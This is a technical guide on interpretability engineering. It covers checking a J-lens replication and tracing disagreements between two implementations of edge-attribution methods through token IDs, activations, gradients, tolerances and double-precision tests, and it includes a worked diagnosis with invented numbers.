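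The two checks make a broken gradient an unlikely explanation for this result. The reduction test covers the normalisation, the unembedding and the ranking but bypasses the computed $J_\ell$, while the finite-difference test covers the derivatives that go into $J_\ell$. Neither tests the choice of positions and prompts to average over, which can change the results substantially. When the replication skipped the first 32 tokens of each sequence, the J-lens's typical rank for the correct token in early layers improved from 8,320 to 408, though it still lost the comparison at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from skipping early tokens in their models.

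*JLence*, which reproduces the J-lens on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models, has a test that covers part of this gap. At the last layer, the derivative is the identity matrix when the source and target positions match and zero otherwise. A sequence of $S$ tokens has $S(S+1)/2$ pairs in which the target isn't earlier than the source, and the positions match in $S$ of them. The averaged matrix must therefore have $2/(S+1)$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the code returned this matrix. The pseudocode by Gurnee and colleagues divides by $S$ instead of the number of pairs, so its diagonal would be 1. For sequences of equal length, the two matrices differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.

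The checks also can't show whether an experiment measures the right thing. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at matching their own model's next token, so the GPT-2 result agrees with the original paper on that measure. They mainly claim that the J-lens is better at finding intermediate concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the next token. The replication's other measure, predicting the tokens one to five places further on, also favoured the logit lens. That measure is closer to what the J-lens is meant to capture, but it still tests later text rather than intermediate steps.

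*JLence* comes closer to testing the main claim, with a prompt that asks for the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" between 2nd and 4th by layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked it between 173rd and 7,962nd in the middle of the network. However, the logit lens matched or exceeded the J-lens on next-token agreement in that model's middle layers. In the 7B model, the J-lens had higher agreement, with 10.7% at layer 19 compared with 2.7% for the logit lens.

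The GPT-2 result is therefore probably a correct measurement of next-token prediction in small models, and only weak evidence against the claim about intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues published prompts whose intermediate concepts are known, so the same GPT-2 code could test that claim directly on the prompts that GPT-2 can answer.

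## Locating the gap between two implementations

Known-answer tests can show that a program is wrong, but they don't always show where. Two correct programs can also disagree because the teams chose different settings. In both cases, the quickest way to find the cause is to compare intermediate results in the order the programs compute them, because the first mismatch may cause all the later ones.

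Tran and Dang (2026) ordered their checks this way in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, where they fine-tuned the same language model in PyTorch and in their own framework. They found 17 faults. Two arithmetic errors changed the model's loss by 0.0003. A wrong chat template, the text placed around each question and answer, changed it by 0.15, about 500 times as much. In *Numbat* (Tran and Dang, 2026), a related project on image recognition, they found that their JPEG decoder had slightly altered every pixel. These are only two cases, and neither involves attribution, but comparing inputs takes almost no effort, so it makes sense to do it first.

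### A minimal setup

Both teams start with one short prompt pair, a batch size of one, fp32 and the plain attention kernel. This removes padding, averaging over prompts and most of the rounding error. If the scores now agree, the disagreement came from one of the settings the teams changed.

TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for developers who add models to the library, has a similar checklist. It recommends fp32 and plain attention in both implementations, because optimised kernels can hide bugs. It also recommends using raw weights, turning off dropout, and testing a one-token prompt first, then one of five to ten tokens, then longer prompts.

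According to the guide, most bugs in newly added models show up on a one-token input. But such an input can't test where a head attends, because the only position gets a weight of 1 whatever the query and key are. If the two implementations match on one token but differ on five, the likely causes are the queries, keys, position encodings and mask.

It also helps to check that an fp32 run uses full fp32 precision. With TF32 switched on, Nvidia GPUs read only the first 10 binary digits after the leading 1 in each input to a matrix multiplication, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026). PyTorch leaves TF32 off for matrix multiplication by default, but a script may have turned it on.

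### Eight comparisons

1. **Token IDs.** Each program tokenizes the raw prompts itself. The IDs, position numbers, masks and answer tokens must be identical. From here on, both programs receive the same list of IDs.
2. **Logits.** If they differ by the same amount for every token in the vocabulary, one team has probably centred the unembedding, and the teams should compare log-probabilities instead. For any other mismatch, step 4 finds the layer.
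3. **Metric.** If the logits match but the metric doesn't, the programs use different answer tokens, positions or formulas.
4. **Activations.** The teams compare these layer by layer from the embeddings upwards, on both prompts.
5. **Gradients.** These start at the output and go backwards. At the logits, the gradient of a logit difference is 1 for the right answer, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for every other token.
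6. **Edge scores at each position.** The teams match them by edge name and keep their signs.
7. **Summed scores.** The sum runs first over positions and then, once the teams bring back more prompts, over prompts.
8. **Selected edges.**

The teams stop at the first mismatch, fix it and restart from step 1, which takes little time on one prompt pair. They should judge the fix by whether the mismatched step now agrees, not by whether the final scores are closer.

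Step 4 is necessary even when the logits match, because weight processing can change activations without changing predictions. The teams compare activations before gradients because the gradient through a nonlinear operation depends on the operation's input, so a wrong activation usually makes gradients wrong too. For EAP-IG, they repeat step 5 for each blend of the prompts. For an attribution graph, they also compare the lists of active features before comparing gradients.

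Step 1 has to start from the raw text. In the fine-tuning study, comparing the rendered text exposed the wrong chat template, but comparing the two untrained models' losses did not. Tokenizer settings can also differ between models with the same architecture, so TransformerLens advises reading each model's configuration file.

### Finding the layer

Modular's *Layer comparison* gives a script for step 4, written for people who port models to the company's MAX software. It saves each layer's output in both versions, matches the outputs by name and prints three measures. This is the example report:

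| Layer | Cosine similarity | Largest absolute difference | Largest relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 1.000000 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 0 | 1.000000 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000004 |
| Layer 1 | 0.999432 | 0.193 | 0.965 |
| Final normalisation | 0.998457 | 0.147 | 0.837 |

Layer 1 used a different activation function from the reference. Its cosine similarity is still above 0.999, so someone who checked only that measure might accept the layer as a match. Cosine similarity also ignores constant factors, so the absolute difference is a safer measure. The next step is to compare the attention and MLP outputs inside layer 1.

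Hugging Face models can return the residual stream after each block, but queries, keys and MLP outputs need hooks. In the GPT-2 and Llama code, the last item in the returned list comes after the final normalisation, so it won't match the raw stream from the last block even when both implementations are correct. Saved activations should be copies, because later code may overwrite the original tensor.

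An early error makes every later layer look wrong, which can hide a second error. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for debugging distributed training that avoids this problem. The tool overwrites each module's input with the same tensor in both programs, so a module whose output still differs has its own error. The same method works for attribution code, using forward hooks.

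The TransformerLens guide lists recurring bugs, which it says are in order of frequency, though it gives no counts. The table shows the main ones.

| First mismatch | Common cause |
|---|---|
| Logits, although queries, keys and values are close | Different settings for rotary position encoding |
| Attention output, although queries, keys and values match | Wrong number of key and value heads, or heads split in the wrong order |
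| Embeddings | Missing scale factor, as in Gemma |
| Residual stream, by a constant factor | Missing offset in the normalisation gain, which some models store as the gain minus one |
| Extreme logits | Missing soft cap |
| Normalised activations, by a tiny amount | Different constant $\epsilon$ in the normalisation |
| First MLP, although its gate matches | Gated MLP connected as an ordinary one |

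The case in the first row can occur because the model rotates queries and keys after the usual hooks read them. Most of these bugs come from rewriting a model's forward pass. TransformerLens gives this as a reason for the new loader in version 3.

### Tolerances

Steps 2 to 7 need a limit on how much difference rounding can explain. The TransformerLens guide gives limits for the largest absolute difference from the Hugging Face model.

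| Precision and attention kernel | Expected difference |
|---|---|
| fp32, plain | Usually below 0.00005; suspicious from 0.0001 |
| fp32, optimised | Below 0.0005 |
| bf16, plain | Below 0.01 |

These are rules of thumb from one codebase. The limit for the optimised kernel is half the roughly 0.001 difference that TransformerLens reports elsewhere. The bf16 limit is too strict for large values, because neighbouring bf16 numbers between 2 and 4 are already 0.016 apart, so two logits in that range either match exactly or exceed the limit.

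Hugging Face's *Legacy model contribution* allows a difference of 0.001 for a newly ported model, which is loose enough to hide a small bug. PyTorch's comparison function is stricter. Its fp32 defaults allow 0.00001 plus 0.0000013 times the expected value, or 0.000023 for a logit of 10. According to drisspg (2025), these defaults are meant to allow only for rounding error. They suit a single operation better than a whole model, where rounding errors accumulate.

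A team can also measure the limit for its own model, as TTrace does. It runs the reference program twice, changing the input by about one rounding error the second time, and records how far each activation and gradient moves. A difference between the two implementations that is much larger than this movement is suspicious. Jiang and colleagues found that correct bf16 programs differed by roughly one rounding error, relative to the size of the tensor, and that two bugs caused differences about 100 times larger. Those are relative errors of 40% or more in bf16, so the result doesn't show that the method would catch a subtle bug.

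The allowed difference between two implementations' attribution scores should depend on the size of the scores. A difference of 0.00001 hardly matters if the largest score is 1.0, but it matters if the largest is 0.0001.

### The double-precision test

Rerunning both programs in double precision (fp64) can distinguish rounding error from a real difference without a fixed tolerance. According to the TransformerLens guide, a difference that stays the same size is a bug, and one that shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude was rounding error.

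The factor follows from the two formats. An fp32 number has 24 significant binary digits and an fp64 number has 53, so each rounding error is smaller by a factor of

$$2^{53-24} = 2^{29} \approx 5.4 \times 10^8$$

This is between eight and nine orders of magnitude. If $\varepsilon$ is the relative size of one rounding error, the difference between the two programs is approximately

$$D(\varepsilon) \approx B + K\varepsilon$$

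Here $B$ is the difference that would remain in exact arithmetic, and $K$ depends on how each program orders its operations and how much the model amplifies small errors. Switching to fp64 shrinks the second term but does not change $B$.

| Difference in fp32 | Difference in fp64 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.00000000000006 | Rounding |
| 0.00003 | 0.00003 | The programs compute different things |
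| 0.00003 | 0.0000002 | A small real difference under the rounding, or part of the model still running in fp32 |

The test can catch bugs that pass a fixed tolerance. Suppose one program uses $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ in RMSNorm and the other uses $10^{-6}$. If the mean square of the input is 1, the outputs differ by about 4.5 parts per million. An output of 4 is then off by 0.000018, which is well within the fp32 limit, but the difference does not shrink in fp64.

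Some models don't run fully in double precision even when they are set to fp64. According to a Transformers commit shown on SemanticDiff, the library usually runs sensitive operations, such as softmax, in fp32. *Correct the output dtype of rmsnorm_func*, by ag0, shows a normalisation function that converts every input to fp32. If only one of the two programs does this, single-precision rounding remains and looks like a bug. The teams have to remove these conversions for the test. They should also convert the weights to fp64 before any processing, so that folding and centring don't add fp32 rounding.

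The test can also mislead when the program makes a discrete choice, such as which expert processes a token, whether a feature exceeds its threshold or which edge takes the last place in a circuit. Suppose rounding makes two programs route a token to different experts in fp32, and the logits differ by 0.02. In fp64 they may choose the same expert, and the difference then shrinks to about $10^{-14}$, a drop of far more than eight orders of magnitude. If the routing scores are exactly tied, the programs may still choose different experts in fp64, and the difference stays at 0.02 even though neither program has an arithmetic error. A tiny real difference in a routing score can also change the expert and produce the full 0.02, which makes the bug look much larger than it is.

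When two programs make different discrete choices, the solution is to compare the numbers that determine the choice, then force both programs to make the same choice and compare the rest. The same method applies to ReLU in the backward pass, because its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, although its output is continuous.

### Separating hook errors from weight-processing errors

Activations and gradients can differ between implementations because a hook reads from the wrong place or because one program has rewritten the weights. TransformerLens distinguishes these causes with a matrix of test models that changes the hook names and the weights one at a time.

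| Version of GPT-2 in the new loader | Hook names | Weights | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | New | Raw | Hugging Face |
| Compatibility mode without processing | Old | Raw | Older loader, unprocessed |
| Compatibility mode | Old | Processed | Older loader, processed |

If the default version doesn't match Hugging Face, the error is in the forward pass. If it matches but the second row fails, the likely cause is a hook. If only the third row fails, the cause is the weight processing. Two teams with their own code can use the same design by running one team's hooks on the other team's weights.

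The TransformerLens guide recommends finding a faulty processing step by switching on each step by itself. The first one that introduces a difference is the cause. Each trial needs a freshly loaded model and a comparison of log-probabilities, as in step 2. If no single step causes the difference, pairs are worth testing, especially folding the normalisation weights and folding the value biases.

### From symptom to cause

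When only the final scores are available, the pattern of disagreement can help locate the cause. A team can divide one program's score by the other's for every edge scoring well above the noise floor, then check whether the ratio depends on position, layer or kind of edge.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The same ratio on every edge | One program sums where the other averages, or the metrics have different scales | Run one prompt pair of equal length in both programs; if the ratio remains, compare the gradient at the logits and the sum over positions |
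| A ratio of −1 | Opposite order of subtraction, or a loss instead of a metric | Compare the activation difference and the gradient separately; exactly one should have the opposite sign |
| For one target, a ratio that varies only by position | One program reads the gradient after the normalisation | Print the normalisation scale at each position and compare it with the ratio |
| Equal values after sorting, but not edge by edge | Different storage order, or scores assigned to the wrong edges | Match the scores by name; if they still differ, patch one disputed edge exactly |
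| A mismatch only on padded prompts | Mask, position numbers or the position where the code reads the metric | Pad a single prompt and print the score at each padding position |
| One class of edges at zero | A hook that never ran, or a detached or frozen tensor | Count how often each hook runs and print the size of its gradient |
| Equal scores but different circuits | Signed or absolute ranking, ties, cutoff or pruning | Give both selection functions the same file of scores and count the edges before and after pruning |

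These are starting points, because different errors can produce the same pattern. Two errors together can also produce a pattern that isn't in the table.

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. Teams A and B compute EAP scores for GPT-2 small with the same processed weights and frozen normalisation scales. The clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which has five tokens, and the corrupted prompt has "key" instead of "keys". The table shows four edges into the layer 5 MLP. Team A's scores are correct.

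| Source | Team A | Team B at the start | Team B after the first repair | Team B after the second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 2 | −0.80 | −0.72 | −0.16 | −0.80 |
| MLP 4 | −0.65 | −0.52 | −0.13 | −0.65 |
| Head 4.6 | −0.60 | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.60 |
| Head 3.1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

In the first comparison, the scores from A and B all agree in sign and have a correlation of 0.98, but their two-edge circuits differ. A selects MLP 2 and MLP 4, while B selects MLP 2 and head 4.6. Approximation error should not explain the disagreement, because two programs that use the same formula should have the same error. The largest difference between scores is still 0.13 in double precision, which rules out rounding.

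The token IDs match, and the logits differ by at most 0.00002. The metric, the activations and the gradients at the logits also match, but B's gradients at the targets are too large. For the MLP in layer 5, they are 4.0 times too large at "keys" and 6.0 times at "cabinet".

The teams then compare the gradient of the residual stream between layers, and it matches everywhere, so the backward pass is correct and B must be reading the gradients in the wrong place. The normalisation scales at the two words are 4.0 and 6.0, the same as the ratios, so B's hooks come after the normalisation layers.

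After B moves the hooks, the gradients match, but the largest difference in the final scores rises from 0.13 to 0.64. A team that judged the repair by the final scores might undo it.

The scores at each position now match as well. For MLP 2, both teams get −0.60 at "keys" and −0.20 at "cabinet". But after the programs combine the positions, each of B's scores is a fifth of A's. The prompt has five tokens, which suggests that B averages over positions instead of summing. On a pair with nine tokens, the ratio becomes one ninth, which confirms this.

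The first error had multiplied the scores by 4 or 6, and the second had divided them by 5. For MLP 2, B had computed (4 × −0.60 + 6 × −0.20)/5 = −0.72. The errors nearly cancelled only because the prompt's length was close to the normalisation scales. With the same scales and a 20-token prompt, B's scores would have been 20% to 30% of A's. Changing the prompt length is therefore an easy way to expose such cancellation.

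After the second repair, the largest difference is 0.000003. In double precision it falls to about $6 \times 10^{-15}$, as expected for rounding.

The teams then restore their usual settings one at a time: a batch of prompts of equal length, padding, the optimised attention kernel, lower precision and finally the full dataset. At each step, each team compares its new scores for the test pair with its own earlier scores and with the other team's, which shows whose program changed. If bf16 moves the scores by up to 0.01, the two-edge circuit stays the same, because the scores for MLP 4 and head 4.6 are 0.05 apart. If they were 0.005 apart, the teams would need fp32 to agree on the circuit.

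### What to publish

Another team can run this procedure without the original authors' help if a paper comes with the following:

- **Versions.** The exact revision of the model weights and of every library, along with the GPU, driver and operating system.
- **Settings.** The number format, attention kernel, TF32 setting, batch size and weight-processing steps, along with the metric, baseline, sign convention, gradient points and selection rule.
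- **Token IDs.** The clean and corrupted prompts as the model received them, with position numbers, masks and answer tokens.
- **Named edges.** A signed score for each edge at each position, before any sum or absolute value, and the final list of selected edges.
- **Reference tensors for one prompt pair.** The logits, every source's output on both prompts and the gradient at every target.

PyTorch doesn't guarantee bit-identical results across releases or between a CPU and a GPU. Results can also vary by GPU model. With TF32 on, AMD's MI300 rounds sums down, while Nvidia's GPUs round to the nearest value. Some of the difference between them therefore has a consistent direction, and averaging over prompts may not remove it.

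Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* describes a tool that records every module's inputs and outputs and can save the full tensors. By default it keeps only the first and last layers, so the user has to turn that setting off to keep the rest. It also disables gradients, so the user has to save those with their own hooks.

The files are small. For the five-token pair on GPT-2 small, the outputs of 157 sources on two prompts and the gradients at 445 targets take up about 12 MB in fp32, and the scores of all 32,491 edges at each position take up less than 1 MB. Saving the tensors in double precision doubles the file size but lets the other team run the double-precision test too.
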